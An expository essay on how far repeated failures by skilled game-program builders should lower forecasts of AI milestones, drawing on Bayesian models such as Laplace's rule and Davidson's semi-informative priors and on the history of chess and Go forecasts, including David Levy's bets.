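# How Much Repeated Failures by Skilled Practitioners Should Change Forecasts of AI Capabilities

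## What is the question, and what must a reader know first?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often concern goals that skilled people have pursued for years without reaching. Those people usually know the problem better than anyone else. A forecaster has to decide how much their failures should lower the estimated chance of success next year, or within ten years. Games are a natural place to look for an answer because programmers have worked on them since the 1950s and have left unusually good records of their results.

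A case from Go, an East Asian board game, shows the difficulty. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the leading Go programs, guessed that a machine would need "maybe ten years" to beat a professional on even terms. Seventeen months later, in October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. Silver and Hassabis (2016), announcing the result in *AlphaGo*, wrote that experts had expected it to take at least ten more years for a program to beat an elite player. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, told Scientific American that Go players had thought much the same, and that he had expected Fan Hui to win.

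The guess of "maybe ten years" may have been reasonable, even though the win came within seventeen months. Suppose it meant an even chance of success within ten years, with the same annual chance of success throughout (the probability that the milestone is reached in a given year if it has not been reached before). That annual chance is a little under 7 percent, and the probability of a win within seventeen months is about 9 percent. Events with a 9 percent probability are common, so we would need a set of cases, not one early arrival, to show that practitioners in general give their failures too much weight.

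A practitioner, or insider, is someone who builds systems for the task in question, as Coulom did. An expert player such as Fan Hui is not a practitioner, and neither is an outside forecaster. Let T be the arrival date, when a machine first reaches a stated milestone, such as beating the world champion in a match. A forecaster assigns some probability to each coming year, and perhaps some to "never", then learns that n serious attempts have failed. The question is how far this should lower the probability of success by year t, from P(T ≤ t) to P(T ≤ t | n failures), and whether the lost probability should go to later years or to "never".

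It is harmful to give failures either too little weight or too much. A forecaster who dismisses them will predict breakthroughs that do not come. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, blames the overambitious goals of early AI research for the funding winters that followed. A forecaster who gives failures too much weight will be unprepared when success comes, as many were in 2016, when AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players "a decade before many experts thought possible" (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*).

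### Four kinds of evidence

People who say a problem has resisted all efforts may mean any of four things, and Go in 2015 offered an example of each.

A failed attempt, the plainest kind of failure, is a serious effort that falls short of a stated level of performance. The International Go Federation's *Deep Learning Takes Computer Go to the Professional Level* reports that in October 2015 Zen, a strong Go program, lost a match without a handicap 3–1 to Franz-Josef Dickhut, a former German champion. That same month, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in a private match. Zen's loss was sound evidence about Zen and programs of its type, but it had very little bearing on AlphaGo, which was a different type of program and had not yet been shown to the public.

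A plateau is a period in which measured performance hardly rises although work continues. Plaat describes Go programs as stagnant around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo. Repeated failures can happen without a plateau. For example, a chess program might lose to the champion every year for ten years while gaining fifty rating points a year. A forecaster can extend the program's rating curve to estimate when it will reach the champion's level, which is called trend extrapolation.

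A practitioner's predicted date is a judgement about the past failures. Coulom, for example, knew the record when he guessed ten years. A forecaster who lowers the odds once for the record and again for the guess therefore counts some of the same evidence twice. Treating agreement among practitioners as separate evidence creates the same problem. Most Go researchers outside DeepMind did not expect a champion-level program soon, and *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* acknowledges that they had good reason, since Go was much harder than any game machines had mastered.

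But the doubters described in that 2019 paper had all seen the same losing programs, so if ten of them had predicted the same date, that would have been little more informative than one prediction.

The reasoning behind a forecast can matter more than its date. David Levy, a chess master who has spent most of his adult life working in computer games, used to say that a program would reach world-champion level in Go in about 2035. He explained why in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. Strong Go players often cannot explain why one position is better than another, and he reasoned that programmers who could not extract that knowledge from experts could hardly make rapid progress. We call this a method-bound forecast because it assumes that only the forecaster's current method can reach the goal. Levy concluded, "I was wrong". AlphaGo's builders trained it on 30 million moves from expert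 games, and no expert had to explain any of them.

Finally, some people claim that the goal is impossible. Silver and Hassabis write that people had thought it impossible to judge who would win from an arbitrary position, which is one part of the Go problem. Such claims are hard to use because "impossible" may mean impossible with known methods, within a working lifetime, or in principle. Only impossibility in principle would justify raising the probability that the goal is never reached, and Go is plainly not impossible in that sense. The game is finite, so a large enough search would play it perfectly, even if no computer will ever be large enough to run it.

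All four concern building machines. Failing at the task oneself is a different matter, as an example from chess shows. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes how the programmer Ken Thompson computed perfect play for every position with king and queen against king and rook. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the ending against his program. Browne, who had the queen, failed on his first try. After long study he succeeded on his second, on the last of the fifty moves the rules allowed. A grandmaster had failed at a task that a machine already did without error. The same distinction matters for open mathematical problems, because their long histories consist mostly of people failing to find a proof, and for most of that time nobody was trying to build a machine that would find one.

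### How a game program chooses a move

The classic design goes back to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, around 1950, and has two parts. Tree search examines the program's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on, to some fixed depth. An evaluation function then scores the positions at the ends of the branches without searching further. In chess, the score starts from the values of the pieces. Measured in hundredths of a pawn, Regan gives 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. The score is then adjusted for such things as the safety of the king.

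The program works backwards from these scores, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move wins a knight against every reply except one, which captures the program's queen. A second move keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. The program scores the first move as the loss of a queen and plays the second.

The game tree is hard to search because it is so large. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means 1.5 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Programs can skip a branch as soon as they find a reply that rules it out, which at best cuts the number of lines to roughly its square root. Go was also hard because nobody had found a quick and reliable evaluation function for it, and faster searching did not solve that problem.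 Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, got around it by judging positions from the results of many simulated games.

That was a new method, a change in the basic way a system works. Incremental progress is improvement within one method, through faster hardware, tuning, more data or added knowledge. Failures with an old method may be good evidence about the next incremental improvement but much weaker evidence about what a new method will do.

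### Ratings, ranks and handicap stones

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If a player leads an opponent by d points, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a rating lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316 and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 7.6 points in ten games. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2500 on the international chess scale. Garry Kasparov, who was world champion when Deep Blue beat him, peaked at 2851.

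The formula also shows that a single match can be weak evidence of which player is better. A machine rated 100 points below the champion has an expected score of 0.36 per game. If one ignores draws and treats the games as independent, it will still win a six-game match about one time in eight. A machine rated 100 points above the champion is already the better player, but it will lose or tie such a match more than a third of the time.

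Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. When players of different strength meet, the weaker one may place extra stones on the board before play starts. One amateur rank is worth roughly one stone, so a 3-dan gives a 1-dan two stones to make the game equal. Professional ranks are much closer together, at a third of a stone or less. Programmers can use handicaps to measure partial success. A program that beats a professional after receiving four stones has reached a milestone, but it may still be far from winning the even game that Coulom had in mind.

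### When the milestones fell

| Game | Date | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook | Became man–machine world champion |
| Chess | May 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Go | October 2015 | AlphaGo | Beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 |
| Go | March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| Go | May 2017 | AlphaGo | Beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 |
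| Poker | January 2017 | Libratus | Beat leading professionals at one-on-one no-limit Texas hold'em |
| StarCraft II | 2018 | AlphaStar | Won test matches against professionals |

The rows are not equally demanding, so a date means little without its milestone. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, above Kasparov's best rating. It does not use Deep Blue's victory nine years earlier, because winning a match does not establish a higher rating. Even the rating comparison is loose, because Elo ratings are strictly comparable only within one pool of players. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) settles on 2017 for play at the top human level, although the date for first beating a professional would be 2015.

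A long run of failure preceded each of the older dates. Christopher Strachey's 1951 checkers program could play a complete game, but Chinook's title came 43 years later. The first complete chess program dates from about 1957, 40 years before Deep Blue's match, and the first Go program dates from 1968, 48 years before Lee Sedol's defeat. These similar intervals are weak evidence of a rule, because effort, hardware and methods all changed along the way and three games make a small reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate).

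All three are also successes. A list of famous victories makes failure look temporary because it leaves out the games that machines still lose. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter the record. Programmers add to it by choosing targets they think are within reach. Plaat writes that Jonathan Schaeffer began work on Chinook in 1989 believing that the technology for a world-class checkers program already existed.

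### Games as a test case

Games are useful for studying forecasts mainly because their results are well recorded. The rules determine who has won, rating lists track playing strength from year to year, and tournaments produce dated records of losses as well as wins. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) describes milestones as problems that push research forward but are narrowly defined. That narrowness helps forecasters because it leaves no room to dispute an outcome, such as Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo.

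The same features make games easier than most human work. The rules stay fixed, winning is unambiguous, and practice is fast. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that a computer can run through millions of simple board games in a second. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. No one can repeat a clinical trial or a lawsuit a million times to find out what works, so a barrier that fell suddenly in Go might have lasted much longer in medicine or law. Theorem proving is closer to Go in this respect, because a computer can check each finished proof.

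*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) argues that success in any single game cannot establish human-level intelligence, because there are so many games and machines play them so differently from people. That seems right, but a test of forecasters needs only goals described in advance, recorded attempts, and dates everyone can agree on.

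## In theory, how far should a failed attempt move a forecast?

How far a failed attempt should move a forecast depends on how likely success was beforehand. If a chess program had almost no chance of beating the champion this year, however promising its method was in the long term, its defeat should barely change the forecast. The defeat is strong evidence against the method if a sound method would probably have won. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, can be used to calculate the change. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the failures under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. People disagree about which hypotheses to start with and what counts as one attempt, but not about the arithmetic.

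### Laplace's rule

The simplest starting point is near-total ignorance. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be of tomorrow's sunrise who knew only that the sun had risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for failures. Let each year be a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and let every value of p between 0 and 1 be equally likely at the start. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)^n, so each failure shifts weight from high values of p to low ones. The chance of success on the next trial is then

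1 / (n + 2),

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (n + m + 1).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after 40 failed years the chance of success is 1/42, or 2.4 percent, in the next year and 10/51, or about 20 percent, in the next ten years. After 80 failed years, the ten-year figure is still 11 percent. However long the record of failure, the chance of success approaches 1 as the forecast period lengthens, so the rule assigns zero probability to success never happening.

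Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Davidson counted from the end of 1956, the year the Dartmouth conference launched the field. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

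Davidson thought this too high because the rule's starting forecast is too high. Before any failures are recorded, the rule gives a one-half chance of success in the first year and a 10/11, or 91 percent, chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never start with odds that good. He argued that a forecast that starts much too high will still be too high after the forecaster adjusts for the failures. The Jeffreys prior, another common way of expressing ignorance, gives an only slightly lower chance of 82 percent for the first ten years.

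Davidson also objected that the answer depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials the chance of success in the first decade is 83 percent, and with monthly trials it is 99 percent. Trial length matters much less after many failures. After 40 failed years, the ten-year forecast is 19 percent with two-year trials and 20 percent with monthly ones. A defender of Laplace's rule made this point in an online discussion, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Davidson agreed, but replied that the problem fades only after a wait so long that, under the rule, earlier success would have been almost certain. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction for events spread over time. With no past successes, the formula is m/(n + m), where n and m are now lengths of time, and 40 failed years again give 20 percent for the next ten.

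Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, raises a more basic objection to Laplace's rule, which roughly implies that whatever has lasted for some time will last about as long again. Someone who reasoned this way about a month-old building would expect it to come down in another month. We expect it to stand much longer because we know how long buildings usually last. The rule is safe only when the length of the record is our main evidence, and a forecaster usually knows something about how long similar projects take.

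### Davidson's framework

Davidson kept the constant but unknown chance of success and let the forecaster say how hard the problem looked before work began. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial. A second number, v, controls how quickly the estimate falls as trials fail. Davidson called it the number of virtual successes, because one can picture prior beliefs as a set of imaginary earlier trials, v of which succeeded. After n real failures, the chance on the next trial is

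1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the effect of v. If a forecaster starts with a chance of 1/100 and one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/200 after 100 failures. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/110, because the forecaster was much surer of the difficulty to begin with. Davidson favoured values of v between 0.5 and 1.

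With v at 1, the chance of success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). If the first-trial probability is 1/100, the chance of success in the first 16 years of work is 14 percent. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next 16 is 9 percent. If the first-trial probability is 1/1000, the same failures lower the forecast only from 1.6 percent to 1.5 percent, so someone who always expected the work to take centuries learns almost nothing from them. Davidson concluded that failure up to 2020 was a good reason not to put the probability of AGI by 2036 above about 15 percent, but could not by itself justify going below 5 percent.

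The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on N, which Davidson chose by looking at reference classes. Science and engineering have often reached ambitious goals within decades. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, but they had built an atom bomb by 1945. Based on such cases, he thought there should be at least a 5 percent chance of AGI in the first 50 years, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 or more. He admitted that his list of achievements had a selection bias. Technologies that transform all of society are much rarer, and he used them to set an upper limit of 1/100. His best single guess was 1/300.

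A trial can also be defined as a set amount of growth in research inputs, such as researchers or computing power. The number of researchers in a typical scientific field grows by about 4 percent a year, so Davidson treated each 4 percent of growth as one trial. AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, so each calendar year counted as nearly three trials. He also tried counting each 20 percent increase in computing power as a trial. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researchers and 15 percent with computing power. The last estimate was higher partly because some of his computing-based versions began counting failures later.

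Assuming more trials per year can raise the forecast, even though it also multiplies the past failures. With three trials a year instead of one, the 64 past failures become 192 and the 16 future trials become 48. If N is 300, the forecast rises from 4 percent to 9, because N is large enough to outweigh the extra failures. With Laplace's N of 2, it stays at 20 percent. Davidson did not offer any of these numbers as a complete forecast, since he deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were and how fast they were improving.

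A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the framework "useless" and denied that a research field has any clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. A related complaint was that the framework treats every trial as equally promising. The reply was that the first-trial probability and the reference classes behind it largely determine the result anyway. If that is right, the result depends mainly on which past projects one thinks are similar, and only slightly on the record of failure. Davidson also conceded, in his exchange with the defender of Laplace's rule, that knowing about the failures may have influenced his range for the first-trial probability, in which case he counted them twice.

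The assumption of a constant chance is also unrealistic. Davidson compared it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so the chance of success is tiny at first, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, the two models agreed to within a factor of two. But they agreed because he assumed that forecasters don't know how many steps remain, and in games they can usually get some idea of that from a rating list.

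Suppose a forecaster also allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, giving it a 20 percent probability and applying Laplace's rule to the other 80 percent. By 2020 the failures raise the probability that AGI is impossible to more than 90 percent and leave less than a 2 percent chance of AGI by 2036. If the forecaster replaces Laplace's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 29 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent. The forecaster who thought early success less likely ends up with the higher forecast because 64 years of failure were less surprising.

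### Problems of unknown difficulty

In all these models success is a draw that might come up in any year. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictured a problem instead as having a fixed difficulty D, the total effort at which it gives way. Often nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. He suggested picking a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y, and treating every doubling of effort between them as equally likely to contain D. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

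log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose the range runs from 1 unit of effort to 1,024, which is ten doublings. Each doubling starts with a 10 percent chance of containing D. If the first five bring no success, D must lie in one of the other five, so the chance of success in the next doubling has risen from 10 to 20 percent.

But each doubling takes as much effort as everything before it. The first unit of effort beyond the minimum doubles the total and has a 10 percent chance of success. After 32 units, one more unit has less than a 1 percent chance. The chance per unit keeps falling until total effort reaches about 377 units, when less than a doubling and a half remains.

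Whether a forecaster should become more hopeful about next year depends on how fast total effort grows. If effort stays at one unit a year, the next doubling of the total takes 32 years, and the 20 percent chance of success is spread across them. If the total doubles every two years, as it might when computers are improving quickly, the whole 20 percent falls within the next two years.

Without an upper limit, Cotton-Barratt's model of extreme ignorance is a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling has the same chance of success no matter how many have failed. Laplace's rule is similar after a long run of failures, giving about an even chance per doubling. After 40 failed years, it gives a 49 percent chance of success in the next 40. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen also argued for a Pareto distribution in work on AGI, but MIRI's *New Paper* explains that they were predicting when people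 would have a clear idea of how much progress was still needed, not when AGI would arrive.

Cotton-Barratt named cases where giving each doubling of resources an equal chance of success would be a poor guess. Sometimes we already know a slow, repetitive way to reach the goal, so a good deal of the probability belongs at the amount of resources that method would need. Sometimes we can see that success is not close, as with fusion, where nobody thinks that spending another $100 today will solve the problem today.

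His ten doublings leave out the possibility that no amount of effort is enough. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, analyzed a search for something that may not be there. In their example, there is an 80 percent chance that a missing letter is in a desk. If it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time.

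| Drawers found empty | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

One student found a neat way to get these numbers by treating the 20 percent chance that the letter is elsewhere as two extra drawers that nobody can open. There are then ten equally likely places, and each empty drawer removes one. After four failures, six places remain, four of them in the desk, so the long-run hope is 4/6 and the hope for the next drawer is 1/6.

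The same reasoning applies to the ten doublings. If there is a 20 percent chance that the problem is insoluble, each doubling initially has an 8 percent chance of solving it. After five failures, the chance of ever succeeding has fallen from 80 percent to 67 percent, but the chance of succeeding at the next doubling has risen from 8 percent to 13 percent.

People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave such problems to 61 university and high-school students, some about the desk and some about a late bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 got the direction of both changes right, and none gave a correct set of numbers. Two-thirds of the answers relied on holding one of the probabilities fixed. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" When they redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group solved the problem,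 but none of those students could then solve the bus problem. The participants were students solving puzzles rather than practitioners judging their own field, but the two questions are just as easy to confuse when the subject is a machine.

Under Laplace's rule, failure always lowers the chance of success on the next trial, but in the desk example failure raises that chance, because each empty drawer leaves one fewer to search. Trying a larger machine or an untested idea may be like opening another drawer, while entering much the same program in next year's tournament is closer to reopening the same one.

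### Two routes to the same goal

A field can also succeed by changing its method. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the current method can reach the goal. If it can, it has a 20 percent chance of succeeding each year. Separately, there is a 5 percent chance each year that somebody reaches the goal with a new method.

Then ten years pass without success. This would happen with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107, if the current method can reach the goal, and with certainty if it cannot. The probability that the current method can reach the goal therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.107/1.107, or 9.7 percent. The absence of a successful new method doesn't affect this step, because it was equally likely whether or not the current method can reach the goal.

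The forecast is the chance that at least one route succeeds in the next ten years, which is 1 minus the chance that both fail. The new route fails with probability 0.95^10, or 0.599. Before the ten failures, the current method fails with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.107), or 0.554, so the forecast is 1 − (0.599 × 0.554), or 67 percent. After the ten failures, the current method's chance of failing over the next ten years rises to 0.913, and the forecast falls to 45 percent.

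| Failed years so far | Belief that the current method can work | Chance of success next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14.5% | 67% |
| 5 | 25% | 9.7% | 53% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.8% | 45% |
| 20 | 1% | 5.2% | 41% |
| No limit | 0% | 5.0% | 40% |

Such failures can never lower the ten-year forecast below 40 percent, because the new route alone has a 40 percent chance of reaching the goal in that time. A practitioner with the same beliefs who considered only the current method would start at 45 percent and drop to 9 percent after ten failures. That practitioner could be right about the current method and still be far too pessimistic about the goal.

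The 40 percent floor depends on the assumed 5 percent annual chance of a breakthrough, and nobody knows that chance so exactly. Ten years without a successful new method are evidence about that figure too. If the forecaster treats 5 percent as a first guess and revises it by Davidson's formula, with N at 20 and v at 1, the ten-year forecast no longer has a floor. It declines slowly, from 64 percent at the start to 32 after ten failures, 21 after twenty and about 14 after forty.

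A decade of failed attempts should count against new methods only if people were seriously looking for them, not if every team spent the decade tuning the same kind of program.

The two routes may also both fail because the problem itself is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can keep working on old approaches or use resources to think of a new one. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds sooner on an easy problem, and a flawed one never succeeds. When an approach fails, the solver cannot tell whether it was flawed or the problem was hard.

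Failure with one approach can therefore make another look better. In one of Wu's illustrations, the solver starts with even odds that the problem is easy and even odds that any given approach is valid. A valid approach succeeds twice as fast if the problem is easy. After one unit of fruitless effort on the first approach, the chance that it is valid is 20.1 percent. After another fruitless unit on a second approach, that chance rises to 20.8 percent, because the second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, which would help explain the first. In Wu's model, this small increase is enough to make the best strategy return to abandoned approaches. If the solver knows the difficulty from the start, going back is never worthwhile.

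How the solver spreads the effort matters much more. With the same numbers, one failed unit on a single approach raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 percent to about 55. Further failures with that approach bring the probability back down, to almost exactly 50 percent after five units, because the solver becomes convinced that the approach is flawed, and failure with a flawed approach is not evidence that the problem is hard. If the solver had instead spent one unit on each of five different approaches and failed every time, the probability would be 72 percent.

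### When ten failures count as three

Attempts can also share a weakness unrelated to the method. Ten teams might all use the same generation of computers or depend on one funding programme. In the earlier example, a method had a 50 percent chance of being able to reach the goal, and each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success if it could. Ten independent failures lower the probability that the method can work to about 10 percent. But the ten teams might instead all try in the same year on the same kind of machine, with an even chance that it is too slow for any of them. If the method can work, each team has a 40 percent chance of success on a fast enough machine and no chance on a slow one, so the average per attempt is still 20 percent.

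If the method can work, the probability that all ten teams fail is now 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6^10), or 0.503, and belief in the method falls only to 33 percent. About three independent failures would have had the same effect. Adding teams hardly helps, because even a thousand teams would all fail if the machine were too slow. One attempt on a faster machine would be a better test.

Old failures similarly count for less when the annual chance of success is rising. Suppose the current method, if it can work, has a 2 percent chance of succeeding in the first year, rising by 2 points a year to 20 percent in the tenth. After ten years of failure, the probability that the method can work is 23 percent, compared with 10 percent if the annual chance had been 20 percent throughout. The first five years supply only about a quarter of the evidence against it. If the current method's annual chance then stays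 at 20 percent and the new route's stays at 5 percent, the forecast probability of success in the following decade is 53 percent instead of 45 percent.

Davidson gave very old failures less weight, to allow for the slower technological progress of earlier times. One could start counting failures in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. He found that even this early start could lower his higher estimates for 2036 towards 5 percent, but not much below it.

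In games, ratings often show how little an early failure should change a forecast. By the same Elo arithmetic as before, a machine rated 400 points below the champion will win a six-game match less than once in a thousand tries. A forecaster who thinks the machine is five years from the title and one who thinks it is fifty years away should both expect it to lose, so its defeat does little to settle their disagreement. They would learn more from how fast the rating gap is closing.

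## Did chess programmers' failures foretell when a machine would beat the champion?

Chess programs had been playing tournament players since the 1960s, so forecasters could watch the rating gap close, but their forecasts still missed by as much as thirty years. In the first two decades, the people who built or promoted chess programs expected a machine to beat the champion far too soon, while by the early 1990s several leading programmers thought it would take much longer than it did, even though the machines were improving quickly.

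### Early optimism and Levy's bet

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in a talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, writes that some researchers at the time thought whoever mastered chess would have found the core of human intelligence. Simon published the prediction with Allen Newell in 1958. Their team had recently found a way to skip useless branches of the game tree. This saves a lot of work only if the program looks at the best moves first, and they had not foreseen how hard it would be to order the moves.

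Simon and Newell had almost no failures to learn from when they predicted that a machine would beat the chess champion. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) dates the first program to follow all the rules of chess to 1958. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* puts the actual wait for a machine to beat the champion at 39 years, and *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* records Simon's later remark that he had been off by a factor of four.

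By 1968 chess programmers had had some failures. That year David Levy, then the Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy of Stanford, another founder of the field, in a casual game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. In Newborn's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalled that he thought this "utter nonsense" and offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary. Donald Michie, the host and a leading British AI researcher, immediately took half the bet. Seymour Papert of MIT, who would have preferred a five-year bet, and the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki later put up £250 each. Around 1974 Michie, who was planning to work on a chess program himself, doubled his stake, bringing the total to £1,250.

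A few weeks before the party, Levy had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok had written with other MIT students. The best program of the day, MacHack, played like an average tournament player, with a rating of about 1500. An American master needs 2200, so McCarthy was betting on a gain of at least 700 points in ten years. Levy played the deciding match in August 1978 against Northwestern University's Chess 4.7. By his account in *The intelligent gamer* (Levy, 1984), it had a rating of about 1850, so programmers had made half the gain McCarthy needed. Chess 4.7 won a game, but Levy won the match. He then won a second bet, for another five years, against the computer scientist Dan McCracken.

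Up to that point, a forecaster who looked at how badly the programs were losing did better than one who trusted the AI researchers. But the bet was a fairly easy test for the sceptic, because Levy had made himself a specialist in beating computers. His maxim was to do nothing but do it very well, which meant avoiding sharp exchanges and waiting for the machine to get into a bad position.

He had also drawn too strong a conclusion from the early failures. In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he had watched programs make moves he did not think they could find, and he told the magazine Omni that a computer would certainly be champion in due course. The best players would be "wiped out by sheer force of computer power", he said in the interview, which survives in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be…*

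### What speed bought

Faster computers played better chess because they could search deeper. Each extra ply (one move by one side) multiplies the number of positions to search by about six, even when the program skips useless branches. In the 1970s programmers found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. A computer six times as fast could therefore play about 200 points better with no added chess knowledge, and each doubling of speed added nearly 80 points.

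| Machine | Year | Positions examined per second | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.7 | 1978 | about 4,000 | about 1850 |
| Belle | 1983 | about 100,000 | 2203 |
| Deep Thought | 1990 | 750,000 | 2552 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million | about 2880 |

From Chess 4.7 to Belle, speed rose 25-fold. Under the rule, that should have added 360 points, and the actual gain was about 350. From Deep Thought to Deep Blue, speed rose about 270-fold, which should have added more than 600 points but seems to have added about half that. Deep Blue's rating is rough, since it comes from very few games and a different rating pool. But Robinson (1995) had already estimated that above a rating of 2500, doubling the speed added only about 40 points, which would give a gain of about 320.

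Many AI researchers were slow to accept how much speed could do. Belle won the 1980 world computer championship. In a 1990 collection he edited with his colleague Jonathan Schaeffer, Tony Marsland, a chess programmer at the University of Alberta, called that win perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search could more than make up for missing knowledge.

Even Ken Thompson, Belle's author, apparently thought in November 1981 that brute force, meaning the search of every move to a fixed depth, had hit a "brick wall". According to *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a message on an early computer network, he expected a computer champion in 25 to 30 years, that is, between 2006 and 2011. Within two years Belle had a master's rating. In May 1990 Thompson wrote in the preface to Marsland and Schaeffer's collection that the champion's defeat was "in sight" (Thompson, 1990).

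Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Thought and Deep Blue, recalled that people would plot chess programs' ratings and say the line was going to tail off at about 2200. When programs passed 2200, he said, people raised the predicted limit to 2400, and then to 2500 (interview reprinted in Müller and Schaeffer, *Man Versus Machine*, 2018).

Chess programmers disagreed widely about when a machine would beat the champion. At a 1982 tournament, Monroe Newborn, a programmer and organizer, predicted it would take five years. Kathe and Dan Spracklen, who wrote a successful program for home computers, said fifteen, and Thompson said more than twenty. The most common guess was about 2000. The Spracklens correctly predicted the year, 1997, but the guesses were spread so widely that one of them was likely to be right. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that in 1984 a panel of experts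 could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top player.

### Levy's curve and Levy's guess

Levy's 1984 article gave ratings of just over 1600 for the best programs of 1974 and 2203 for Belle in 1983, a gain of about 67 points a year. A straight line through those two figures reaches in 1992 the 2780 rating that Bobby Fischer held when he retired. Levy also predicted in the article that a grandmaster would lose a tournament game to a program within ten years. This happened four years later, in 1988, when Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen.

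In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), Levy predicted when a program would beat the world champion, but accounts of his prediction differ. In the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), Jay Whitley summarized a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn. By Whitley's account, Levy had extrapolated from programs' ratings between 1967 and 1985, and the curve reached champion level in 1994. In HuffPost UK in 2016, Levy recalled naming 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning champion. Whitley wrote before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot have influenced his account, but the article may have given both dates, and either would have been a very good forecast.

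Levy's personal guess, 2014, was much worse. He gave it in a survey, also reported in the book, of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada. Leaving out anyone who said "never", their average answer was 2005, and Whitley put the median at about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Thought's chief designer, said 1994, David Cahlander said never, and Robert Hyatt, the author of the rival program Cray Blitz, said 2000.

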